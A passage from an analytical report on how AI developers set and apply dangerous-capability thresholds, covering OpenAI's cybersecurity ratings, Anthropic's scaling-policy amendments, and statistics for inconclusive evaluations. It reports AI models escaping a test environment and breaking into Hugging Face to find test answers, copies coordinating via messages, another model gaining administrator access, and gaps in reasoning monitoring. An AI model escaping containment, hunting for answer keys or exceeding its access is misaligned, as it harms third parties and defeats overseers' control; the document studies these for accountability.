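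But MASK measures whether pressure makes a model contradict what it otherwise says. The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that this has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic loss of control that the limit was meant to guard against. A model could pass while being dishonest 49 percent of the time, and even perfect honesty on MASK would not rule out other dangers. The post also noted that xAI had played down one model's MASK results because the model was meant for coding, although the limit contained no exception for coding models. A good entry therefore has to state which models it covers. xAI published a newer framework in June 2026, so these figures show the company's approach in 2025.

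OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement has the opposite fault. A model reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. This is closely related to the danger that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's control. But critics say the threshold can hardly be falsified. OpenAI names no test for a superhuman scientist and doesn't say how many months "several" is. The criticism is slightly too strong, because OpenAI does give an example of a generation, the step from o1 to o3.

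Measurement is a bigger problem than wording. The research group Epoch AI estimates that better methods halve the computing needed to train a language model to a given level every 4.5 to 14.3 months. If researchers later found that it was halving every 2 months, progress would have sped up about sevenfold from the slowest rate in that range, well past OpenAI's line, but little more than doubled from the fastest. Two honest teams could look at the same data and disagree about whether the model was Critical.

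The equivalent threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a rate of progress double the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic clarifies what "double" means with an example in which effective computing normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubled progress means roughly 81-fold growth. Staff must still judge whether automation plausibly caused the acceleration.

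### The case that it is too early

Anthropic has made the main argument against specific advance criteria. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it reported that capability levels set in advance had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". In its July 2026 policy, it still says that it can't give highly specific detail in advance about which tests it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

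Anthropic had moved in this direction before. In October 2024, it stopped relying on prespecified tests, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It argued that such tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, granted in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. But he argued that rigid ones can bind a company to measures that do little for safety, and that staff who find a rule unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose. He also described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capabilities that would have forced a pause. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, though he was hardly a neutral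 judge. If he is right about the pressure, a strict rule can distort the measurements it depends on.

These are good reasons not to name, in 2026, the test that will decide a question in 2029, but much weaker reasons not to name the test that staff will run next month. However fast its tests change, a company must know which one it is about to run, and it can write down beforehand how it would interpret each result. If nobody can say what score would indicate danger, no score on that test can be reassuring. Anthropic accepted much of this reasoning when it added safeguards because it could not rule out the risk.

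As a compromise, Reed and colleagues propose that a developer publish an indicative set of results that would suggest the model was riskier than expected, without promising to apply it mechanically. The developer could revise its interpretation as it learned more. McCaslin and colleagues likewise allow changes after registration if the developer acknowledges them. Gekker and colleagues would have experts argue about a threshold while they design the test, because disputes do more damage after the results are known.

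Provisional criteria also relieve some of the pressure that Karnofsky described, because they let a developer decide what counts as crossing a threshold separately from what happens next. Calder's staff will find it easier to admit that a model has crossed the line if the automatic consequence is a public explanation and a review than if it is a shutdown of the company's main project. The drawback is that a promise to explain is easy to keep, since a developer could cross every line it had drawn and publish a fluent explanation each time.

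No list of criteria will cover everything. OpenAI learned a great deal about its models' hacking ability from the Hugging Face breach, which was not a test. An entry can therefore let unplanned evidence raise a model's designation at any time, but require a logged reason before such evidence lowers it. The rule deliberately makes lowering harder because commercial pressure favors lower designations.

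Suppose that Calder registers its 200-question test in March. In May, two rival models score above 90 percent, with still no sign that they help novices in a laboratory. Calder's staff write in the log that a high score is now only weak evidence that a model would give such help. They keep the rule that 120 correct answers provisionally put a model above the threshold, state that only a laboratory trial could reverse that classification, and record that they have not yet tested their next model. They test it in July, and it scores 88 percent. Calder chose the trial before it knew this score, so critics can't say that the score motivated the choice, though they can still argue that it was the wrong trial.

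## Applying the same standard from one model to the next

A developer could write down its criteria before every test and still choose more convenient criteria each time. An outsider has to compare several decisions to notice this.

Suppose Calder tested another model last year, counted refused questions as correct, and got a score of 55 percent. This year it tests the new model, counts refusals as wrong, and gets 57 percent. Both scores are below the threshold of 60 percent, so the two decisions look alike. But under last year's method, the new model scores 63 percent and crosses the threshold.

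The outsider lists the wording of the rule, the evidence, the determination and the dates for each release, then checks whether the rule or the evidence changed. If the rule changed, the outsider asks whether the change made a strict answer less likely, whether the developer had already seen the new model's results, and whether it announced the change. The outsider can then apply both versions of the rule to both models. If both versions give the same answers, the change probably did no harm. If only the new version clears the new model, as at Calder, the developer should explain the change.

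The rule applied to each model has to include the tests and the developer's interpretations as well as the published wording. In February 2026, for instance, OpenAI compared its models' scores on a virology test with the average expert's score of 22.1 percent. By July it was using 31 percent. The change didn't affect the models' classification, because OpenAI already treated them as High in biology, and the models in each report beat the figure used there.

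### OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings in 2026

OpenAI is a good test case because it kept the same written cybersecurity thresholds from February to September 2026. During that time, it rated several models, one of which broke into another company. Any change in its standard must therefore have come from its tests or its interpretations.

A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with decent defenses. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, either of which is enough:

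- The model can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". It must be able to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and "without human intervention". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.
- Starting from "only a high level desired goal", the model is able to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

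| Date in 2026 | Model | Main evidence | Determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Passed all three cybersecurity tests, a first | High, as a precaution |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Found promising flaws in hardened software but built no complete exploit | High, below Critical |
| 11–13 July | Unreleased research model | Led the break-in at Hugging Face | No published rating |
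| 7 August | Astra | Strong early results | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September | Astra | Built working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Critical |

### A strict rating and a narrow reading

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests: hacking puzzles, attacks on flawed web applications, and longer operations in a simulated network. Every earlier model had fallen short on at least one of them.

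OpenAI had recently made the network test harder by adding four scenarios, so part of the rule had changed. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed 8. On the 11 older scenarios, the newer model still led 10 to 8, so the additions didn't create the improvement. Readers can check this because OpenAI also ran the older model on the new scenarios.

OpenAI also had a reasonable argument for a lower rating. It considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of a set of challenges that required planning an attack in several stages. OpenAI still chose High because it could not rule that level out, which is some evidence of good faith.

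OpenAI made a more convenient decision in the same report. The safeguards for a High model include protections against the model misbehaving when the company uses it heavily for its own work. OpenAI was monitoring most internal use, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against such risks. It wrote in a note that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It explained that it had meant the framework to require these protections only when a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

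The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework and therefore California law. Since January, the state's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, citing indirect tests of autonomy and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already topped rankings for completing long tasks unaided. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and said he did not find them ambiguous. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

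OpenAI's reading has a sensible rationale, since a model that can hack but cannot stay on task for long poses less risk of sabotaging its developer. The reading also didn't contradict any previous decision, because no earlier model had reached High in cybersecurity. But OpenAI published this narrower reading on the same day as the first rating it applied to, and did not change the framework's text. This differs from the soft defection described earlier mainly because OpenAI did it openly.

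A more serious problem is that OpenAI treated uncertainty inconsistently in the same document. It could not tell whether the model was High in cybersecurity, so it assumed that it was. It also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but took the lack of evidence in that case as a reason not to require the safeguards. Being cautious about autonomy would have required OpenAI to improve its internal monitoring before it could use its own model widely. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was avoiding that burden, but an even-handed team would have explained why it treated the two cases differently.

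### The rule-out two days before the break-in

OpenAI gave the High rating to more models over the following months, including smaller ones. In May, it treated a model from its Instant line as High in cybersecurity for the first time (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). In July, it did the same for all three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna.

OpenAI also ruled out Critical for Sol, the most capable of the three models. The only test that its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists for that level had the model work for days on widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Sol found credible flaws and turned some into partial means of attack, but it never produced a complete working exploit by itself. Its main weakness was judging which flaws deserved further effort.

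This was evidence about the first condition for Critical, but it was less informative about the second, which concerns planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from a general goal. OpenAI wrote that Sol had been unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in its cybersecurity testing, but it listed no separate Critical-level test of that ability.

Two days after OpenAI published this rating, its models began to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about the same size as Sol. Sol played a smaller part, mostly by reusing methods and passwords that others had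 already found.

The break-in revived the February dispute. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that a model that had spent days attacking another company clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. Even under OpenAI's narrow reading, a model with that autonomy and High cybersecurity ability needed protections during internal use. OpenAI later disclosed that its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning had not covered the tests in question. It estimated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

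OpenAI could reply that the safeguard applies to large-scale internal deployment, not to tests. It could also point out that people supervised and redirected Sol's multi-day work in the July evaluation, so that work didn't show that Sol could work autonomously. These are fair points about what the company knew on 9 July, but they don't explain why a test of dangerous abilities, with safeguards deliberately reduced, should have had less monitoring than ordinary office use.

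### Was the intruding model Critical?

Several safety experts thought it was. In Nolan's July article for Fortune, Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed that rating and whether it would have Critical-level safeguards before going further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating and said a review was under way.

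Johnston also thought that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the threshold, but he identified a possible argument that they hadn't. The first condition refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether those used against Hugging Face were severe enough. Meeting the condition might require an attack that gave deep control of an operating system.

That objection doesn't affect the second condition, which has no severity requirement. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that autonomous agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the framework's wording. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they worked out the target and the method themselves.

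The best argument against a Critical rating is that no single copy of the model did all this. Many copies left messages for one another and shared their findings, which OpenAI believes let them achieve far more than one could have alone. The framework rates models but doesn't specify how many copies may work together. But OpenAI's own Critical-level test of Sol let the model pursue many lines of investigation in parallel, so it would be odd to disregard teamwork in a real attack.

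On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) promised to take the incident to its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee under the Preparedness Framework once its review was complete. Its summary of 26 August does not rate the intruding research model. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, so it had not designated the research model Critical by then. OpenAI does not appear to have published an outcome of the framework review.

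A Critical rating would have required OpenAI to halt the model's development. Even without one, the company had stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives by 25 July, and it restricted access to the files. The missing rating probably made little difference to this model. It matters more as a precedent, because outsiders still don't know whether a successful real-world attack counts toward the second condition. If it does, OpenAI might have had to reconsider other models of similar ability.

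### Astra's rating and the pause

OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and announced this the next day. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, it acted before it was sure. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity concerns.

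Astra then got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra far outperformed Sol on this test, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In sessions led by experts, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when the computer's browser opened a file, and it found another way to gain full control of an operating system. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September.

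OpenAI seems to have interpreted the definition broadly, erring on the side of caution. Its public account describes attacks on one browser and one operating system, although the first condition requires "many" systems. Its plain-language summary also omits the phrase about severity levels. OpenAI may have had further evidence that it didn't publish. But if the published evidence was enough for Astra, the case for rating the Hugging Face intruder Critical also looks fairly strong.

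GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol for security professionals, is a closer comparison. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI's researchers used it to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined to escape the browser's protective sandbox. The model also helped find serious flaws in a mobile operating system, a database and the core of another operating system. Yet The Next Web reported that OpenAI rated the model High, which is below Critical.

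These achievements look similar to Astra's. They may differ in how much people contributed, which matters because a Critical model must work without human intervention, and in whether the model completed the attack or only found the flaws. OpenAI may well have had good reasons for the two ratings. To show this, it would need to publish how much each model did alone, in the same format for both.

The pause is harder to match to the framework's duty to halt, which lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, the company paused Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and let other Astra work continue. Its announcement of the pause also listed new controls. The duty to halt may have lasted less than a day if specifying safeguards is enough to end it, but if the safeguards have to be in place, OpenAI needs to justify the work it let continue.

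OpenAI gave more than one explanation for its two-week pause in training. In September, it said the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and gave staff time to strengthen the training systems. In August, it had also cited the early evidence about Astra, and it told Fortune (2026) that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". These accounts are compatible, but it is unclear from them whether OpenAI would have paused without the framework. The pause is evidence that the threshold works only if the framework caused it.

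The timing of the final rating also makes it weaker evidence of good faith. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, designated Astra Critical on 1 September, and released it on 3 September. By the time it applied the strictest label, it had already gone through most of the delay and the work on new safeguards. The decision of 7 August is much better evidence because the delay and that work were still to come.

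In September, OpenAI also applied its February reading to its own disadvantage. It wrote that the framework required safeguards even for internal use because Astra combined hacking ability with autonomy. It now monitors every use of Astra-class models with tools, so a new version is monitored even while staff debate its rating. This is a sensible approach to closely related models. On 19 July, in a separate incident, another unreleased model from Astra's family had gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's network.

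### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic has more often changed the text of its policy, so the direction and timing of its amendments matter most.

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, loosened Anthropic's standard for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The standard no longer covered theft by employees who had, or could obtain, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its stricter protections, and had to meet this standard for the first time.

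The change may have been innocent, since defending against trusted insiders is very hard and a company may learn how hard only when it builds the defenses. Honest learning and convenience would both produce last-minute amendments, so timing alone can't distinguish them. It helps that Anthropic put the change in a new numbered version of its policy, but it would have helped more to state whether its security for Opus 4 met the old standard.

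Version 3.0, from February 2026, is harder to classify because it dropped Anthropic's promise to pause but added regular risk reports and a new threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic introduced that threshold less than three weeks after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, which it had placed below an older research threshold based partly on a staff survey.

A model might cross Anthropic's new threshold sooner than the old one. In version 2.2, the higher of Anthropic's two research thresholds was two years of average 2018–2024 progress within one year, which it estimated as roughly a 1,000-fold increase in effective computing. In version 3.4, its example of doubled progress comes to about an 81-fold increase, although the example is only an illustration and the real baseline could be faster. But crossing the threshold now has weaker consequences, because Anthropic no longer promises to pause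 unilaterally. Judging whether Anthropic has become stricter therefore requires comparing both the thresholds and the consequences.

Karnofsky argued that rigid commitments can do little for safety. That argument would apply even if no model were near a threshold, so Anthropic could have made it years earlier. He also described pressure to judge models harmless, which becomes acute only as models approach a threshold. That pressure is a good reason to reform a rule, but any developer that wanted to escape its commitments could cite it too.

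By July 2026, Anthropic had reached version 3.4, four numbered revisions after 3.0. When amendments are this frequent, comparing each version only with the one before can hide a large overall change. An outsider should also compare the current version with the one in force when Anthropic first made each promise.

### When the standard should change, and when consistency is not enough

Tests soon become uninformative if a developer never changes them. OpenAI replaced its old hacking puzzles because its models solved nearly all of them, and it chose 63 new ones that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. The harder test could have put new models back below the High threshold, but all three GPT-5.6 models exceeded it, and Sol scored 96.7 percent. A developer can show that such a change is harmless by running both the old and new tests on at least one model, as OpenAI did when it added scenarios to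 its simulated network.

Outsiders should also avoid punishing developers for becoming stricter. If Calder realizes that it was too lenient with last year's model, it should treat this year's more cautiously and re-examine the old one. The change would look inconsistent in a table, and a critic who counted every difference as a fault would give Calder a reason to repeat its mistake.

Consistency also has no value if the standard is bad. Suppose Calder had set its cut-off at 95 percent and applied it identically to five models that scored between 60 and 90. Comparing the releases would reveal no problem, even if all five models could help a novice make a weapon. Vague standards have a similar weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, called the requirements for safeguards at High "super vague" because it was very unclear how much assurance would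 be enough. Under such a standard, a company can say at every release that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk without contradicting itself.

A developer can also drift past a threshold in small steps. Suppose Calder's models score 50, 54, 58, 62 and 66 percent, and each time the staff report that the new model performs much like the last. Each report is defensible, because a four-point difference is well within the margin of error. But if the staff keep the old rating for this reason, the fourth and fifth models will be rated below a threshold of 60 even though they scored above it. The remedy is to compare every model with the fixed threshold and with the first model in the series.

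The choice of starting point matters for the same reason. In 2026, OpenAI released a Critical model after adding safeguards, which its framework allowed. Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025, the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The two rules are not directly comparable, because the older limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Still, someone who began the comparison in February 2026 would see no change in the rule and would miss that OpenAI had rewritten it less than a year earlier.

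## Handling results that settle nothing

When OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, it treated doubt about the model's hacking ability as a reason to add safeguards and doubt about its autonomy as a reason not to. To judge such decisions, an outsider needs a standard for what a developer should do when it is unsure what its model can do.

Suppose Calder runs its trial with 200 novices and gives half of them the model. Ten of the 100 without the model succeed, and 16 of the 100 with it. The difference isn't statistically significant, so Calder could truthfully announce that it found no significant benefit. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 3-point drop in the success rate to a 15-point rise. The model may slightly lower a novice's chance of success or more than double it, so the trial doesn't show that the model is dangerous or that it is safe.

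### When to act as if the model is dangerous

How sure Calder should be before it skips the safeguards depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, D the loss from a needless precaution, and L the loss from a missed danger.

- If Calder adds the safeguards, it wastes D only if the model is really below the threshold. The expected cost is (1 − p) × D.
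- If Calder skips them, it causes the loss L only if the model is really above the threshold. The expected cost is p × L.

Precaution has the lower expected loss when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to p > D/(D + L). If L is 99 times D, the cut-off is 1/100, so Calder should treat the model as dangerous unless it is at least 99 percent sure the model is not. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) states the same rule in terms of odds.

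Suppose a biological catastrophe would cost $500 billion, and an unprotected model above the threshold has a 1 percent chance of causing one. L is then $5 billion. If the three-month delay costs $50 million, the cut-off is about 1 percent. But Calder's executives might count only the company's own losses from lawsuits and lost customers. If that made L $200 million, their cut-off would be 20 percent. They could read every test result impartially and still accept twenty times as much risk because they left out most of the harm.

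The rule is a simplification. If the safeguards would prevent only half the harm, L should be half as large, and D should include whatever users lose by waiting for the model. People can also honestly disagree about L by a factor of ten, which in this example would put the cut-off between 0.1 and 9 percent. The cut-off reaches 50 percent only if a missed danger does no more harm than a needless delay, and anyone who believed that would have little reason to set a threshold.

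### What a clean test can establish

Suppose Calder's model attempts a dangerous task 60 times and never succeeds. A model with a 5 percent success rate would have about a 1 in 22 chance of failing all 60 attempts, so this result can't exclude a success rate of nearly 5 percent. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that after n attempts without a success, the upper limit of the true rate is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence.

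| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

These limits apply to how often the model succeeds, whereas the decision rule uses the probability that the model is above the threshold. To calculate that probability, Calder also has to state how likely it thought this was before testing. Suppose its staff thought there was a 20 percent chance that the model was dangerous, and that a dangerous model would succeed in 5 percent of attempts and a safe one in 1 percent. After 60 failures, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 2 percent, which is still above the 1 percent cut-off, and it would take another 18 failures to bring it below.

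The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run only one trial. Similar questions cause a milder version of the problem. If Calder's 60 attempts are six questions with ten variations each, a slight correlation within each group makes them worth only about 32 independent attempts.

A clean result also means little if the testers' method would have missed the ability anyway. Kaur recommends trying the method on a model known to have the ability. If the method works on 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, a single failed attempt cuts the odds of danger to a ninth of what they were. If it works on 85 percent of safe models instead, a failed attempt cuts the odds only to two-thirds. Kaur found that developers often build such reference models but almost never report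 how well their methods work on them. In a preliminary review of nine public reports, only one harm rate came with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### Showing that an effect is small

Equivalence testing lets researchers support a claim of safety. They decide in advance how large an effect would matter, called the margin, then check whether the data exclude an effect that large. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction, but only the upper limit matters for a dangerous ability. Calder's registered plan set the margin at 5 percentage points. In its 200-person trial, the upper limit of the benefit was about 14 points, so the model didn't pass. If Calder had recruited 2,000 novices and found success rates of 10 and 11 percent, the upper limit would have been about 3 points, and Calder could have claimed that any benefit was below its margin.

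*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends this method because missing a real danger does more harm than a false alarm. It also calls for trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect worth worrying about.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, describes a test in which 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology worked on new biological procedures, some with the model and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored about twice as high. Anthropic noted that Opus 4.6 gave no statistically significant improvement over its predecessor, but with so few people the test could have missed a sizable improvement. Anthropic had better evidence from its graders, who broadly judged none of the plans to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

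Before the trial, Anthropic registered that it would count the threshold as reached only if it saw a significant difference between the groups and some complete successes. Registering this was good practice. But a developer with such a rule can make a reassuring result more likely by recruiting fewer people, because a small trial is less likely to find a significant difference. An equivalence test removes this incentive, because a small trial leaves too wide a range of possible effects to pass.

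The margin can still be too generous. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase in performance as an example of the smallest effect of concern, whereas Anthropic used a 2.8-fold increase for a bioweapons trial in 2025. A model that tripled performance would be acceptable under the fivefold threshold but not under Anthropic's.

### How firearms examiners count "inconclusive"

Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to score inconclusive answers. A firearms examiner compares the marks on two cartridge cases and decides that they came from the same gun, that they came from different guns, or that the comparison is inconclusive. *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) tested 218 examiners on pairs whose origins the researchers knew. For 2,178 pairs from different guns, the examiners correctly said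 "different" 1,421 times, wrongly said "same" 22 times, and answered "inconclusive" 735 times.

The same set of answers from the examiners gives an error rate of 1.0 percent if inconclusive answers count as acceptable, 1.5 percent if they are left out, and 35 percent if they count as errors.

Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argued that "inconclusive" can be a mistake when the marks were good enough to support an answer. If it never counted as one, an examiner could report an almost perfect record by avoiding every hard case. Biedermann and Kotsoglou replied in 2021 that calling an inconclusive decision an error is a contradiction in terms, because the examiner hasn't made a claim that could be false. They are right about the logic, but a court still needs all three counts, because hearing only "1 percent" gives it a misleading impression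 of how often examiners can recognize that a different gun was used.

The pattern of inconclusive answers is also informative. The same examiners answered "inconclusive" for about 1 percent of pairs from the same gun and 34 percent of pairs from different guns. It may simply be harder to tell different guns apart than to recognize a match, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

Whether the model exceeds the 60 percent threshold also depends on how Calder's 12 refused questions are scored. It scores 57 percent if they count as wrong, 63 percent if they count as correct, and 60.6 percent if they are left out. An outsider should therefore ask for the raw counts, then check whether a developer's unclear results lead to a lenient determination more often than a strict one.

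### A precaution that had consequences

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons, known as AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reported that Anthropic applied them because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

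Anthropic could have made a case for the opposite decision. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), people with only the internet scored 25 percent, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent, which was 2.53 times as high. This ratio was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every participant's plan contained critical failures.

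But the 63 percent score had an uncertainty of 13 points either way. At the top of that range, the improvement would have been about 3 times, above the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, improved scores by 1.70 times, and even the top of its range was about 2.1. Anthropic ruled out the need for the stricter protections for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. This rough comparison ignores the uncertainty in the internet-only group's score, but it suggests that Anthropic considered what the results could rule out, not just whether each score was below the threshold.

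Epoch AI asked whether Anthropic's tests supported the decision. Under the rule above, the tests would support it if they left a large enough chance that Opus 4 was dangerous, even if they didn't show that it was.

The designation also led Anthropic to put protections in place. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes filters that check conversations for weapons-related content in real time, more than 100 security controls, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make a model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

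*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic started preparing these measures before any of its models required them. Much of the work was therefore done by the time it had to decide about Opus 4, which made a strict answer easier. Anthropic had also loosened its security standard eight days before the release. The decision is still good evidence that it took the uncertainty seriously, but some of the credit belongs to the earlier decision to prepare.

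### When the tests for automated research ran out

Anthropic had a separate threshold for AI that can do AI research. A model crossed it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written argument that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level.

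The evidence was already becoming thin for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reported that the model's scores had just reached the level below which the company could easily rule out the threshold. Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of the model for programming, and none believed it could fully automate the job.

Anthropic then promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Such a report would meet the main requirement for models above the threshold, so Anthropic no longer expected its threshold tests to be "load-bearing". This was a sensible way to reduce the pressure on a doubtful judgment, because the company would do most of the required work whatever it concluded.

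Opus 4.6 went further past the tests' limits. It scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks, above Anthropic's rule-out line of 0.6. On another task, it made a program run 427 times faster, well above the 300-fold speedup that represented 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests could no longer help rule out the threshold. It called the case for ruling it out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and wrote that the model was in a "gray zone".

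High scores on these tests didn't prove that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, who must also manage vague projects for weeks and decide what matters. But the tests could no longer rule it out, so Anthropic needed other evidence. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic asked 16 people whether better tools could, within three months, let the model replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The final count in the system card was 0 out of 16.

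Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would prevent a rule-out. Its survey for Opus 4.5 also covered heavy users, while the one for Opus 4.6 deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure. The broader group was more representative, but heavy users may know better what a model can do with the right tools. Anthropic could have kept the two surveys comparable by reporting the heavy users' answers separately.

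### METR's review of the survey

METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR had access to the questions and to summaries of the follow-up conversations, which Anthropic had not published.

METR found that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1 percent had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 49 percent. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

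The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told participants at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. It put the crucial question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor problem and did not think it was inappropriate in itself to tell people the survey's purpose.

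METR was also concerned that Anthropic had contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. They might feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries. Anthropic did have a reason to contact them, since several of the five had contradicted themselves, for instance by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks. But some of the other 11 might have too. To find mistakes in both directions, Anthropic should have checked everyone's answers for contradictions or interviewed a random sample from each group.

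One of the five never directly answered the follow-up question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but its February Risk Report said that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Accurately reported, 15 people saw less than a 50 percent chance after the follow-up and one had not directly answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from an updated version of its review.

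METR doubted that employees can accurately estimate AI's effect on their work. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. That mistake would make a model look more capable than it is, so poor calibration could bias a survey in either direction. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously before it replaced anyone completely, for example if people chose the projects and AI did everything else.

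METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied substantially on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence. The public use came after the release, so Anthropic couldn't have relied on it in February. Anthropic was probably right, but it had not adequately justified its conclusion when it acted.

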